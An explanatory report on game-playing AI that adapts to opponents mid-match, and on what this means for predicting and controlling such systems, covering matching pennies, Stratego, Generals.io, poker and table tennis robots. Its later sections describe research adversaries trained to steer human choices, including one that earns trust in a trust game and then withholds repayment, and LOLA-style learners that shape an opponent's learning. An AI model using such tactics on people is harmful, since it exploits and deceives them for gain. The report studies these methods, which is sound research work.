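# Why AI systems that adapt to opponents mid-game raise questions of predictability and control

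## What does it mean for an AI to adapt to an opponent during a game?

An adaptive game-playing system is a program or robot that changes how it plays in response to its opponent. People do this routinely. A poker player who notices that somebody bluffs too often, for example, starts calling the bluffs. Engineers have built machines that do something similar since the 1950s, and the label now covers poker programs, video-game characters, language models and robots such as Sony's Ace, which the press described as learning mid-game. These systems raise a worry that ordinary game programs mostly do not. If a machine can learn a person's habits within minutes and play against them, perhaps nobody can predict what it will do or keep it within bounds during play.

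How justified that worry is depends a lot on what "adapt" means, and people use the word for at least six different mechanisms. A little game theory helps tell them apart.

### Matching pennies

In matching pennies, two players each secretly choose heads or tails, then show their coins at the same time. One player, the matcher, wins 1 if the coins agree and loses 1 if they differ. The game is zero-sum, meaning the other player loses whatever the matcher wins, and vice versa. A player's *policy* is the rule it uses to choose its next move from what it has observed. "Always show heads" is a policy, and so is "repeat the last coin if it won, otherwise switch".

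Suppose the matcher shows heads with probability p and the opponent shows heads with probability q, independently of each other. The coins agree with probability pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). The matcher's average winnings per round are the chance of agreement minus the chance of disagreement, which simplifies to

(2p − 1)(2q − 1).

If the matcher sets p to one half, the first bracket is zero, so the product is zero whatever the opponent does. This is the matcher's *equilibrium strategy*. In a two-player zero-sum game, such a strategy guarantees the game's value (here zero, the result when both sides play perfectly) against any opponent. Tian, Li and colleagues (2019) point out in *Beating humans in a penny-matching game by leveraging cognitive hierarchy theory* that the equilibrium requires a fresh and independent even chance in each round. A player who strictly alternates heads and tails also shows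 heads half the time, but loses every round to a matcher who has noticed the pattern.

A player that chooses at random gives its opponent no pattern to detect. In *Mind Reader*, a course project at MIT, Satat ran 26 pattern predictors together against a computer that chose at random. The predictors were wrong half the time, and a race to 500 points lasted 997 of a possible 999 rounds. Random play is the equilibrium strategy in this game, which makes it safe, but it gains nothing from a weak opponent. It is also the equilibrium in rock-paper-scissors, and van den Herik, Donkers and Spronck write in *Opponent Modelling and Commercial Games* that a random player finishes in the middle of the table in tournaments of that game. The strong entries try to predict their opponents while staying hard to predict themselves.

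To profit from a weakness, a player needs an *opponent model*, an estimate of how the opponent will act in each situation. Suppose the matcher estimates that the opponent shows heads 60% of the time, so q is 0.6. The second bracket is then 0.2, and the matcher earns most by always showing heads, which makes the first bracket as large as possible. This earns 0.2 per round and is the *best response*, the strategy that earns most against a given opponent strategy.

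Always playing heads also lets an opponent who notices the pattern switch to tails and win every round. *Exploitability* measures how much a strategy loses, relative to the game's value, against the opponent that counters it best. For a matcher who shows heads with probability p, it is |2p − 1|, which is zero for a fair coin and 1 for constant heads. Playing heads less often, but still more than half the time, reduces the potential gain and loss in the same proportion. At p = 0.7, the matcher earns 0.08 per round from the 60% opponent and risks 0.4 per round against the worst one, the same five-to-one ratio as before. If the matcher's model is wrong and the opponent really shows heads only 40% of the time, constant heads loses 0.2 per round even if the opponent did nothing to mislead the matcher. Later work on *safe exploitation*, profiting from an opponent's mistakes while keeping the worst-case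 expected loss under a stated limit, starts from this trade-off.

### What changes, and what stays fixed

A program can respond to everything its opponent does without adapting to that opponent. In *Computers and Automata* (1953), the mathematician Claude Shannon described the simplest case, which he called a dictionary-type machine. For a game as small as noughts and crosses, the designer lists a move for every position, and the machine looks up its move in that fixed list. Many modern programs are more elaborate but similar. They play by a *frozen policy*, whose learned parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) do not change during play, though its moves still depend on what happens. If such a program looks only at the board, it gives the same reply to any two opponents who reach the same position, however different their habits.

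This test is harder to apply when information is hidden. A poker program cannot see its opponent's cards, but it can infer from the betting which hands are likely, then search by playing out possible continuations and choosing the move with the best average result. Its estimate of the opponent's cards changes during the hand and starts afresh with the next deal. The assumption it uses to interpret bets may stay fixed, however, and may describe competent players in general. In that case, the opponent's behavior affects the program's moves only as evidence about the cards. Actual programs often draw inferences about both the cards and the opponent. According to van den Herik and his co-authors, the poker program Poki uses its opponent models both to estimate the strength of a hand and to predict the opponent's next action.

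When an AI uses an explicit opponent model and a counter-strategy, its estimate of the opponent changes during the match, but the procedures for updating that estimate and choosing a reply stay as the designers wrote them. *Challenging local realism with human choices* (2018) describes a small example, the adversary in the BIG Bell Quest, an online game that collected human-made random bits for physics experiments. The program predicts a player's next entry from patterns in that player's earlier ones, looking back over three entries at most. For example, if a player usually enters a one after two zeros, it predicts a one the next time that player enters two zeros. In *A Model for Reliable Adaptive Game Intelligence*, Spronck calls a model explicit if a description of the opponent exists separately from the decision-making, and implicit if the program has become tuned to an opponent without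 any such description. The difference matters for supervision because engineers can open an explicit model and see its current description of the player.

A system can also use memory to adapt to an opponent, without a separate opponent model. Some neural networks keep an internal state, a set of numbers that they update with each new observation and use to compute the next move. A language model playing a game by text has the record of earlier rounds in its context, the text from which it computes its reply. In both cases, the policy can adapt while its learned parameters stay frozen, because the contents of its memory change. Clearing the memory returns the system to its starting behaviour, but working out what the memory encodes about an opponent is much harder than reading a table of tendencies.

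Other systems change their parameters as they play. In *Competing neural networks*, two simple networks play matching pennies against each other, and when one loses a round, the update rule adjusts its connection weights so that it better predicts the other's next output. The update rule stays fixed while the policy changes. These changes remain after the match ends unless someone restores a saved copy of the earlier weights.

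Retraining also changes parameters, but between matches rather than during them. MENACE, a noughts-and-crosses player made of matchboxes and coloured beads, draws a bead to choose each move. Gardner (1991) explains in *A Matchbox Game-Learning Machine* that the boxes used in a game stay open until it ends. A win then adds three beads of the drawn colour to each box, a draw adds one, and a loss removes one. MENACE's odds of choosing each move in a given position therefore stay the same throughout a game.

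In this report, *within-match adaptation* means only a change in how a system plays that is caused by what it has observed of its opponent during the current match or session. Explicit models of the opponent, memory, and parameter updates during play can all produce it. Reacting to the board does not count, and neither does retraining afterwards, so a press report that a system is "learning" does not establish that it adapts within a match. Dynamic scripting, a technique for computer role-playing games that van den Herik's group describes, is a borderline case. It assembles a character's tactics from hand-written rules and raises or lowers the weight of each rule after every fight. Whether it learns within a match or between matches depends on whether a match means a single fight or an evening's play.

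### From relay machines to video games

In the 1950s, David Hagelbarger of Bell Labs built a machine out of telephone relays that played matching pennies. He gives a practical motive in the abstract of his paper, which Bell Labs later posted as *SEER, A SEquence Extrapolating Robot* (2009). He writes that a computer that adjusts itself to a changing environment might be valuable to the telephone industry, whose many customers have changing needs.

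*On Hagelbarger's and Shannon's matching pennies playing machines* (Breazu, Volovici and colleagues, 2020) describes how the machine worked. It sorted each point in the game into one of eight situations, according to whether it had won the play before last, whether it had then repeated its choice or switched, and whether it had won the last play. For each situation, a counter running from −3 to +3 recorded whether repeating or switching would have won on recent occasions. Because the range was small, new results quickly displaced old ones. If the machine had won its last two plays in the current situation, it followed the counter. If it had won one of the two, it followed the counter three times out of four on average, and if it had lost both, it chose at random.

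Tian and colleagues report that the machine won 5,218 of 9,795 plays. This is 53.3%, or about 0.065 per round in the payoffs used above. Pure guessing would almost never do this well over so many rounds (the excess is about six and a half standard deviations), so the machine had detected some pattern in its opponents' play. The advantage was small, however, and the opponents were laboratory colleagues.

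Shannon's "mind-reading machine" used about half as many relays. It kept the eight situations but viewed them from the opponent's side, and stored only whether the opponent had repeated or switched on the last two occasions in each. If the opponent had done the same thing both times, the machine bet on a third; otherwise it chose at random. It gave up equilibrium play to exploit the opponent's mistakes. Shannon's machine recorded what the person did, while Hagelbarger's counters recorded which choices would have won for the machine, which is closer to an implicit model. In a 1953 memo that LiteratePrograms' *Mind reading machine (AWK)* quotes, Shannon placed his machine nearer to the method of Edgar Allan Poe, whose story "The Purloined Letter" treats the game as one of reading the other player, than to that of John von Neumann, who had analysed it mathematically with Oskar Morgenstern.

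A review in the South China Morning Post says that this machine, with 16 bits of memory, "beat all comers". Mother Jones' *How Understanding Randomness Will Give You Mind-Reading Powers* (2014) names Shannon himself as the one exception. The evidence is firmer on how the two machines fared against each other. The engineers connected them through an umpire machine, let them play several thousand games, and reported that the smaller one won by about 55 to 45. When Breazu and colleagues rebuilt both in software and ran ten contests, Shannon's design led by an average of 55.8 to 44.2 after 100 plays, though it was behind in three of the ten after 50. They attribute this to the machines starting with empty memories, which makes their predictions close to random until they have recorded enough plays.

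Later programs in the same line have done well against people. One built by Tian and colleagues beat 27 of 30 volunteers. That figure counts people rather than rounds, so it is not directly comparable with Hagelbarger's 53%.

By 2005 the question had reached commercial video games, where the main obstacle was publishers' reluctance to sell games that adapted. Spronck, a researcher at Maastricht, defined adaptive game AI as unsupervised learning during play, and reported that publishers feared the characters would learn inferior behaviour. The few games that did adapt mostly adjusted a character's strength or health, or chose among behaviours developers had written in advance. Developers preferred scripts, which are fixed lists of rules, partly because they are easy to understand and predict.

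Spronck listed eight requirements for reliability and regarded four of them as necessary. Learning must be fast enough to run during play, effective throughout (never falling below hand-written behaviour for long), robust to chance events in the game, and efficient enough to get results from few trials. The other four were strong preferences among developers: clarity (results that people can interpret), variety, consistency in how long learning takes, and scalability, the ability to match the player's skill, even if the player is mediocre. Spronck acknowledged that these requirements conflict with one another. Robust learning repeats each test several times, which makes it slower and less efficient, and enforced variety tends to make play less effective. He also wanted the system to remain reliable against players who deliberately try to teach it bad habits.

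The variety requirement calls for characters that players *cannot* predict, because predictable ones are dull. The clarity requirement is that developers understand what the system has learned. A designer can want both, since they concern different observers and different things to forecast. None of the listed requirements covers stopping the system or what it does outside the game, presumably because a boring opponent was the worst outcome considered.

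### Two claims in one worry

The concern about predictability is that a system whose play depends on its opponent may behave in ways that tests against other opponents did not reveal. The concern about control is that people may be unable to keep such a system within intended behaviour, or to stop or correct it in time, particularly if it finds and uses human weaknesses faster than its supervisors can follow.

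Predicting a system can mean forecasting its moves, its results, or the limits of its conduct, and one of these may be possible when another is not. If a program plays matching pennies by tossing a fair coin, nobody can forecast its next move, but anybody can forecast that its average result will be zero and that it will only ever show heads or tails. A system can also surprise people without adapting. Shannon and his colleague E. F. Moore built a machine that played the board game Hex by a fixed principle, an electrical analogy for a good position. It won about 70% of its games against people when it moved first, and it frequently surprised its designers with odd-looking moves that turned out to be sound.

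Forecasts also depend on what the observer can see. Someone who knew the wiring of Hagelbarger's machine and could read its relays could predict its next move with certainty whenever it had won the last two times it faced the current situation. The opponent, who saw only the coins, had to guess. If nobody can interpret a network's memory, its engineer may not be able to predict its moves much better than the opponent can. Predictability therefore depends on how a system adapts as much as on whether it adapts.

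A system can be predictable without being controllable, and the reverse is also true. A matcher that always shows heads is perfectly predictable, but an owner who has no way to switch it off cannot stop it from staking his money. The coin-tosser's moves are unpredictable, yet it is easy to control if its owner can cap the stakes and switch it off. Of the three forecasts, control depends most on the one about limits, because an operator does not need to know a system's next move if the operator knows which moves it cannot make and has time to intervene in the rest.

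## How does a game program predict a player's next move and find a counter?

To adapt to a particular player, a program has to predict that person's moves and then choose a reply. The several methods for doing this differ mainly in how much data they need and whose behaviour they predict. Some of the strongest game programs don't predict the individual's behaviour and assume only that the player is generally competent.

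### Counting a player's habits

The simplest way to predict a player's next move is to count their past moves. The matching-pennies player from the previous section shows heads 60% of the time. The matcher starts without this figure but can estimate q as the share of rounds so far in which the player showed heads. After n rounds the estimate is typically off by about 0.49/√n (the standard deviation of a proportion when q is 0.6), which is 0.15 after ten rounds, 0.10 after 25 and 0.05 after 100. The matcher has to detect a gap of only 0.10, between 60% and an even chance, so ten rounds provide little evidence of it.

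To find the counter, however, the matcher only has to identify which side the opponent favours. Suppose it always picks the side that has come up more often, and tosses a coin if they are level. The probability that it correctly picks heads is then 0.73 after ten rounds, 0.85 after 25 and 0.98 after 100. Picking heads earns 0.2 a round on average and picking tails loses 0.2, so its expected earnings on the next round are 0.09, 0.14 and 0.19 respectively. It therefore takes about a hundred rounds to get close to the 0.2 that the best response earns.

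The tally works only while the opponent's habits stay the same. Suppose the opponent switches to 40% heads after round 100, when the tally stands at 60 to 40. The lead of 20 shrinks by 0.2 a round on average, so the matcher keeps betting on heads for about another hundred rounds, loses 0.2 in each, and gives back roughly everything it won. A common remedy is to give old results less weight. After each round, the program moves its estimate a small fraction, say 5%, of the way towards the latest result, counting heads as 1 and tails as 0. Starting from 0.6, the estimate falls below one half about 14 rounds after the switch. But the estimate is also noisier, and varies by about 0.08 even when the opponent doesn't change. Against a steady opponent, the program therefore bets on the wrong side about one round in ten and earns 0.16 a round instead of 0.2. The small range of Hagelbarger's counters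 involved the same trade-off between adapting quickly and estimating accurately.

A simple count also misses any habit that depends on what has just happened. A player may show heads half the time overall and still repeat a winning choice six times out of ten. Hagelbarger and Shannon both kept separate records for eight situations, which catches such habits but leaves less data for each situation. If the situations are equally common, it takes 800 rounds to see each one 100 times, and every further yes-or-no fact about the past doubles the number of situations. In a large game most positions never recur, so a program has to generalise from similar ones.

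### Inferring hidden pieces and searching

Stratego, a board wargame, is a game of this sort. Each player secretly arranges 40 pieces of different ranks, and a piece's type stays hidden until it fights another piece. A player usually wins by capturing the enemy Flag. The pieces can be arranged in more than 10^33 ways, whereas a Texas hold'em player can hold only 1,326 different hands. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes Ataraxos, the first program to achieve superhuman results at Stratego.

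*Nature* published the work on 30 September 2026. Zewe (2026) reports in *This game-playing AI is the new champ at Stratego* that one difficulty for the researchers was that bluffs lose value the more a player uses them, because the opponent comes to expect them. The value of a move in Stratego therefore depends partly on how often the player would have made the same move with different pieces.

Ataraxos learned by playing against itself. A move network learned which moves tend to win and how to estimate the result from a given position. A separate belief network then learned to predict what the opponent's hidden pieces are. This is an ordinary prediction task in training, because the records of the self-play games include every piece's identity. The network receives the visible board and each piece's history, such as whether it has moved, threatened another piece, run from a threat or passed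 up a chance to attack. For example, a piece that has moved cannot be a Bomb or the Flag, and one that ran from a known Major is probably not a General. The network predicts the hidden pieces one at a time, taking its earlier predictions into account, so it can generate complete arrangements in proportion to how likely they are.

On each turn, Ataraxos draws a set of possible arrangements from the belief network. For each candidate move, it plays the game forward from these arrangements, using the move network for both sides, and stops after 40 moves (counting each side's moves separately). The network then estimates the result from each position reached, and the program averages these estimates to get the candidate move's value. It raises the probability of high-value moves, with a penalty for departing too far from the move network's original probabilities, and picks its move at random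 according to the new probabilities. In its main test, the program ran 1,000 of these playouts per turn and took about 1.26 seconds on a single H100, a data-centre chip.

Sokota and colleagues measured each part's contribution in Elo points. A 100-point lead corresponds to an expected score of about 64%. They caution that Elo is an imperfect measure in Stratego because the randomness of good play can narrow the margins.

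| Version of Ataraxos | Seconds per move | Elo |
|---|---|---|
| Move network alone, no search | 0.004 | 2095 |
| Short search (10 moves deep, 200 playouts) | 0.26 | 2169 |
| Full search (40 moves deep, 1,000 playouts) | 1.26 | 2218 |
| Full search, beliefs that assume a randomly playing opponent | 1.07 | 2148 |
| Full search, no penalty for leaving the move network's policy | 1.26 | 1733 |

Search raised the move network's rating by about 120 points, and the learned beliefs seem to account for part of the gain. The rating was 70 points lower when the program instead used beliefs suited to an opponent who set up and moved at random, though the margins of error on the two figures overlap slightly. Removing the penalty lowered the rating by almost 500 points, leaving the program far weaker than it was without search. Sokota and colleagues explain that the search then overfits to quirks of the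 move network that other opponents don't share. This resembles the error of always playing heads because of a mistaken model of the opponent.

Ataraxos models its opponent as a copy of itself. Its belief network learned from self-play games, and its move network plays both sides of every playout, so the resulting values are for a game against itself, whoever the real opponent is. Its estimate of the hidden pieces changes with every move, but nothing it observes about a person's style in one game affects how it plays the next. By this report's definition, Ataraxos does not adapt within a match.

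In its main test, the program played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, and won 15, drew four and lost one. The series began in July 2025, according to Clubic's *Après les échecs et le Go, l'IA fait tomber Stratego*. The researchers spread the games over three weeks so that Niemeijer could prepare, and paid him $1,000 plus $100 for each win and $50 for each draw. They also told him that the program would not adapt to his play, so he could reuse any weakness he found. The former world champion Vincent de Boer considered this asymmetry a large handicap for the program, according to AtaraxosAI's archive of the games, *Ataraxos vs. Pim Niemeijer*.

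Twenty games against one person is a small sample, and the games were not independent, since Niemeijer could learn from each, but other results point the same way. Visitors to the 2025 Stratego World Championship played Ataraxos 40 times and won twice. The researchers also built a version for Barrage, a shorter variant with eight pieces a side. Its move network, playing without search, beat Niemeijer by 26 wins to 21, with three draws. He then played 50 games against the full program. He had already had 50 games to study how it set up its pieces and a very similar style of play, but the search more than made up for whatever he had learned, and the program won 31 to 14, with five draws.

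What a test of a game program can show depends partly on whether opponents know that its policy is frozen. De Boer notes in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Perolat, De Vylder and colleagues, 2022) that DeepNash, an earlier Stratego program from DeepMind, reached the top three on the Gravon website. It won 42 of the 50 games that its developers counted. Sokota and colleagues, who built the rival program, object that most strong players had left Gravon by then, and that those who remained did not know they were playing a program, so they had no reason to search for a weakness that it would repeat. At the 2023 World Championship, DeepNash won 19 games and lost nine, and most of the highest-ranked players who faced it beat it.

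### Choosing among ready-made skills

A table tennis robot has much less time and data than this. A game goes to 11 points, so the robot may see a player respond to a particular shot only a few times. That is too little data to train a new stroke, but it may be enough to choose among strokes the robot already has. Google DeepMind's 2024 table tennis robot used statistics from the match in progress to help choose among its trained skills.

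In a simple example, a robot chooses between two returns, one to the forehand and one to the backhand. In practice against many players, the forehand return won 55% of points and the backhand return 50%. The designer gives this experience the weight of 20 points for each shot, so the forehand return starts with 11 wins out of 20 and the backhand return with 10. The robot begins with the forehand return and wins only three of its first ten points. That return's record is now 14 out of 30, or 47%, so the robot switches to the backhand return. If the designer had given the earlier experience a weight of 100 points instead, the record would be 58 out of 110, or 53%, and the robot would keep using the forehand return. The weight determines how quickly the robot abandons a return that usually works after a few lost points, some of which will be due to bad luck.

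The robot also learns nothing about a shot it never plays. After a run of successful forehand returns, it might never try the backhand, even if the backhand would win 70% of points against this opponent. To avoid this, designers usually make the program try each option from time to time, which loses some points and makes its next shot harder to predict.

Designers keep a good deal of control over this kind of adaptation, because DeepMind's robot can change how often it uses a skill but cannot invent a new one during the match. Engineers can therefore test each stroke beforehand, though not every sequence of strokes. Even with this adaptation, the robot could not match the best players. Onmanorama's *Robot ‘Ace’ outplays humans, defeats top table tennis players* (2026) reports that no table tennis robot could rival highly skilled humans before Sony's Ace.

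### Recognising an opponent from the record of play

A program that already knows what kinds of opponent exist can learn faster than one without that knowledge. Suppose the matcher knows that half of players show heads 60% of the time and the other half show heads 40% of the time. Each head multiplies the odds that the opponent is a 60% player by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. Against a 60% player, heads lead tails by four on average after 20 rounds, which gives odds of 1.5^4, or about five to one. After 50 rounds the average lead is ten, which gives odds of about 58 to one.

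This method is weak against an opponent who isn't on the list. If a player strictly alternates between heads and tails, the two counts never differ by more than one, so the odds stay near even however long the game lasts. The matcher misses a pattern that would have let it win every round.

In a large game, engineers can't list the kinds of opponent by hand, but they can train a network with memory against a varied set of opponents, drawing a new one for each match without giving the network a label for it. Because the best moves depend on the opponent, training favours a memory that keeps the information needed to tell opponents apart. The trained network can then adapt using only its memory, but what it can recognise depends on the opponents it played in training.

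An agent for the online game Generals.io does part of this. Straka, Lisý and Schmid trained it for seven days on four graphics chips (*Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). In the game, two players spread armies over a grid and try to capture each other's base. Players see only the squares on and next to their own territory, but a public scoreboard shows how much land and how many troops each side has. The agent's network receives the current view, a record of what it saw earlier, and the opponent's land and troop totals over the last 512 turns. From these totals, the agent can infer whether a hidden opponent is expanding or saving up for an attack.

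Straka and colleagues also looked for traces of these inferences in the network's attention heads, the components that set how much weight each part of the input receives. One of the 56 heads appeared to follow the likely position of the enemy base. The researchers divided the board into an 8 × 8 grid of patches and checked where this head placed the most weight in 2,048 self-play games. Before the two sides had met, the patch with the most weight was the correct one on 3% of turns. Once they had met, but with the base still hidden, it was correct on 32% of turns and within one patch on 79%. Random guessing would score 1.6% and 12%.

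This is much harder to read than a counting program's table. The researchers found no clear interpretation for most of the other heads, and they note that their results do not establish whether this one influences the agent's moves. An engineer who wanted to know what the agent had inferred about its opponent could recover little more than one probable location.

The agent also trained only against its current self, so all its opponents at any moment followed the same policy. This training encouraged the network to work out where a hidden base might be, but did little to teach it to tell one player's style from another's. The agent infers the opponent's situation in detail but probably does not distinguish between individual players.

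That was enough for the agent to top the public rankings. The researchers ran the same frozen version for two months, and it came first in all ten weekly standings. It won 946 of 1,147 rated games, including 70% of those against people in the highest rating band. Over a slightly longer period, it beat Mithraaaa, whom the community regards as the best player ever, by 189 games to 67, even though Mithraaaa had 256 games to look for a weakness that the agent would repeat. It also beat shimatetsu, the joint highest-rated human, by 32 to 18. That result is less certain, because a player only as good as shimatetsu would do at least as well by luck about 3% of the time.

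### Choosing moves for their effect on the opponent's learning

The methods so far try to discover how the opponent behaves, but a program can also try to change that behaviour. Suppose the matching pennies player who shows heads 60% of the time starts to learn. This player wins when the coins differ, so after each round it shifts its chance of heads by ten percentage points away from the side the matcher just showed. A matcher that keeps playing heads, the best response to 60%, earns an average of 0.2 in the first round and zero in the second, then loses more each round as the opponent moves towards tails.

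A matcher that alternates does much better. Showing heads gains 0.2 on average and lowers the opponent's chance of showing heads to 50%. Showing tails then gains nothing on average but raises that chance back to 60%. The matcher can repeat this indefinitely and average 0.1 a round in a game whose value is zero. This depends on knowing how the opponent learns, since an opponent that noticed the alternation would win every round.

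LOLA, short for Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness, builds the same idea into a training method. It applies to programs that learn by gradient steps, small changes to their parameters in the direction that most improves their results. Write V₁(θ₁, θ₂) for the first player's average result, where θ₁ and θ₂ are the two players' parameters. An ordinary learner adjusts θ₁ to increase this quantity and treats θ₂ as fixed. A LOLA learner adjusts θ₁ to increase

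V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂),

where Δθ₂ is the learning step that the opponent is about to take. The size and direction of that step depend on θ₁, so the calculation gives the learner credit for behaviour that leads the opponent to learn something useful to it. In its basic form, the method needs the opponent's learning rule, or a good approximation of it, and looks only one step ahead. Some of its successors treat the opponent's whole course of learning as part of the environment, and find out by trial over many repeated matches which behaviour pays.

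A program can influence an opponent who learns during a match even if the program itself does not learn. The alternating matcher follows a frozen policy and ignores the other player's coin. Freezing a system's parameters therefore prevents one kind of adaptation, but the system can still steer people if training has already produced a policy that does so.

### Poker programs and Sony's Ace

The poker programs Libratus and Pluribus established a way to play strongly without modeling the individual opponent. According to Clubic, Libratus beat four leading players in 2017, and Pluribus later succeeded at six-player tables. Both use a family of methods that, according to Sokota and colleagues, work from the information all players share. These methods need more computation as the amount of hidden information grows, so they suit poker but not Stratego.

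Libratus repaired weaknesses in its own strategy overnight, between sessions of its contest. These repairs closed gaps in the program's play instead of targeting a particular person's habits. Pluribus is a more surprising case because it played well against five opponents without modeling each one, even though the guarantee that comes with an equilibrium strategy holds for two-player zero-sum games and not for six-player games.

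Ace, the table tennis robot built by Sony's AI research division, is the system the press most readily describes as adapting. Live Science's *Watch an AI-powered table tennis robot beat elite players* reports that its learning method allows it "to adapt and make decisions faster". The method is model-free reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error without first building a predictive model of its environment. Jacobs's *Sony AI builds a table tennis robot that reacts faster than humans* reports that the training takes place in simulation. Nine synchronised cameras locate the ball, three further vision systems measure its spin, and the trained controller turns these measurements into a stroke. All of this is a response to the ball, and a robot whose policy stayed fixed during play could do it equally well against every opponent.

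Peter Dürr, who leads the project, told Jacobs that Ace reads spin and reacts at a superhuman level, but that professionals are very good at adapting to an opponent and finding weaknesses, "which is an area that we are working on". His comment is consistent with a controller whose parameters stay fixed during a match, though it does not prove that they do. It also makes it unlikely that Ace wins by learning about its opponent.

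In April 2025 Ace won three of five matches against elite players, who had more than ten years' experience and had competed in regional or national championships, and lost both its matches against professionals. According to SlashGear's *Sony's AI Robot Took On Human Table Tennis Pros*, Ace won seven of 13 games against the elite players but only one of seven against the professionals. In December 2025 it faced two elite players and two professionals, none of whom it had met before, and lost only to one of the professionals. Sony also reports wins over professionals in March 2026. These later results come from the company itself and followed months of further work on the robot, so the improvement took place between tournaments, with engineers involved.

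Ace's opponents still found it hard to read. Mayuka Taira, a professional who lost to Ace in December 2025, told Jacobs that because she could not read its reactions, she could not sense which shots it disliked or struggled with. A mechanical arm doesn't show the posture and frustration that reveal this in human players. Dürr adds that Ace learned its own strokes instead of copying people, which leads to unusual timing and shot choices. Both explanations could hold even if Ace learned nothing about Taira during the match.

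Rui Takenaka, an elite player who has both beaten Ace and lost to it, noticed that when he served with complex spin, the ball tended to come back with similar spin, whereas a simple serve produced a return that was easier to attack. Ace's return was thus partly predictable from the serve, and Takenaka could adjust his serves to exploit this. In this account the human adapts to the machine, much as Niemeijer was free to do against Ataraxos.

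### How much does adaptation add to strong play?

The results at Stratego, Generals.io and poker show that a program can play at a superhuman level without adapting to the individual opponent during a match. Ataraxos is the clearest evidence, because the researchers told a leading champion that it would not adapt and paid him to exploit this. Ace is weaker evidence, because it has beaten some professionals but lost to others, and its developers say people are still better at adapting.

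A player that ignores its opponent earns nothing in matching pennies, but it can win games in which the opponent can make mistakes. Against a fair coin, heads and tails do equally well, so the opponent cannot go wrong. Suppose the opponent could also forfeit the round and pay the matcher 0.5. If it did this in 10% of rounds, a matcher that tosses a fair coin would earn an average of 0.05 a round without knowing anything about the opponent. Large games offer many moves like this, such as leaving too small an army to defend a base, which lose ground to any competent player. A frozen policy can win by avoiding such mistakes and punishing them when its opponent makes them.

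It still earns less than it could. If the same opponent shows heads in 60% of the remaining rounds, a matcher that responds by always playing heads earns 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.2, or 0.23 a round, more than four times as much. The gain from adapting is therefore likely to be largest against weak or predictable players, and in simple games where careful play punishes few errors. The contests described here were poorly suited to measuring that gain, because they mostly recorded who won, not by how much, and the best-known results are against experts. The Generals.io agent, for example, lost 40 of its 346 games against people in the lowest rating band. An adaptive version might have lost fewer, but Straka and colleagues did not build one to compare.

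This usually makes adaptation during a match optional for designers. If they want a program to beat experts, they can often keep its policy fixed and accept that it will win less from weaker players. They have a stronger reason to let the program change during play if they want it to win as much as possible from each opponent, or to match the game's difficulty to the player.

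## How well can AI systems predict and steer people or adapt to new opponents?

A match against one person is usually too short for a program to learn how people in general respond to wins, losses and generosity. A designer can teach the program this beforehand, so that it can use the match to learn how this particular person is behaving. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) took this approach in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*. They trained neural networks to steer people's choices in three simple tasks and tested the networks on 660 people recruited online.

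### Training a network to steer people

The researchers first used records of people doing a task under ordinary conditions to train a small network with memory to predict each person's next choice. They then froze this network and used it as a simulated person to train a second network, the adversary. The adversary earned a reward for producing the behaviour the researchers wanted, and learned by trial and error over hundreds of thousands of training steps, which was more practice than real people could have supplied.

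In two of the tasks, both networks ran during the experiment. The predicting network updated its memory after each of the real person's choices, and the adversary used that memory to choose its next move. Neither network's parameters changed during the session, so this is within-match adaptation through memory. The opponent model is explicit in Spronck's sense, but an engineer would struggle to read it because it consists of up to ten unlabeled numbers.

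In the choice task, people picked one of two squares on a screen 100 times. Each pick produced either a smiling face, worth one cent, or a sad one. Before each pick, the adversary decided which squares would win. It had to give each square exactly 25 wins over the task, so it could not make its preferred square win more often. The researchers trained the predicting network on records from 484 people and tested the adversary on 157 new people, who chose its preferred square 70% of the time on average.

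The adversary did this through timing. It tended to place wins on its preferred square when the person was likely to pick it, and to use up the other square's wins when the person was unlikely to see them. Suppose it places all 50 wins in rounds where the person has an 80% chance of picking the preferred square. The person then sees about 20 of that square's 25 wins but only about five of the other's 25. This steering need not reduce the person's wins. In this example they collect 25 on average, the same as if they always chose one square.

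Steering can cost people money in the trust task. In each of ten rounds, the person receives 20 units and decides how many to hand over. The experimenter triples that amount, and the adversary returns 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of the tripled sum. The person gains from handing money over only if more than a third of the tripled sum comes back. The researchers used the records of 232 people who had received random repayments to build two adversaries with different goals. One tried to earn as much as possible. Against 209 people, it opened with generous repayments, cut them sharply once people trusted it, and returned nothing in the last round. It earned significantly more than random repayments did. The other, tested on 155 people, tried to equalise the two players' totals. It left a smaller gap between them than either random repayments or the profit-seeking adversary did, so the same method can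 also steer people towards a fairer result.

In the remaining task, the adversary did not adapt to individuals because it never saw their responses. People saw 350 shapes and had to press the space bar for the common shape but not for the rare one, which made up a tenth of the total. The adversary could only choose when the rare shapes appeared. It placed more of them towards the end, where people in the training data had made more mistakes. The 139 people tested made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the order was random, a small increase of about two errors in 350 responses.

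### From laboratory choices to real contests

Most opponents have much less power than these adversaries had. In the choice task, the adversary decided what each option would pay, so it was more like a casino operator than a rival player. The trust task is closer to a real contest, because the adversary's repayments were ordinary moves under fixed rules, but the adversary could still draw on records of 232 people playing the same game. A company that runs an online game may well have such records, but a program meeting people in an unfamiliar setting would not.

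Dezfouli and colleagues compared the 70% figure only with an even split between the squares, not with a control group of people who received randomly placed wins. The adversary did better against its simulated person, at 76%, and they suggest that the people tested may have differed from those in the training records. They also warn that an adversary can push people into situations that the records don't cover, where the predicting network's forecasts will be poor.

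In a further test, the researchers trained another adversary against Q-learning, a standard learning algorithm. It drew about 73% of the algorithm's choices to the square the adversary preferred, while the adversary trained on human records drew only 55%. Against simulated people, the adversary trained on the algorithm drew 58%. The method therefore depends heavily on modelling the right kind of target, because little of what each adversary learned about one kind of learner's weaknesses carried over to the other.

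### Predicting a move and acting on the prediction

Language models do not need records of a particular game to play it, since a prompt can explain the rules. In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 1,224 two-player games, each with ten rounds and two options per round. After each round, the researchers added both players' choices and scores to the prompt. The models' parameters stayed fixed, so a model could adapt to its opponent only through its context.

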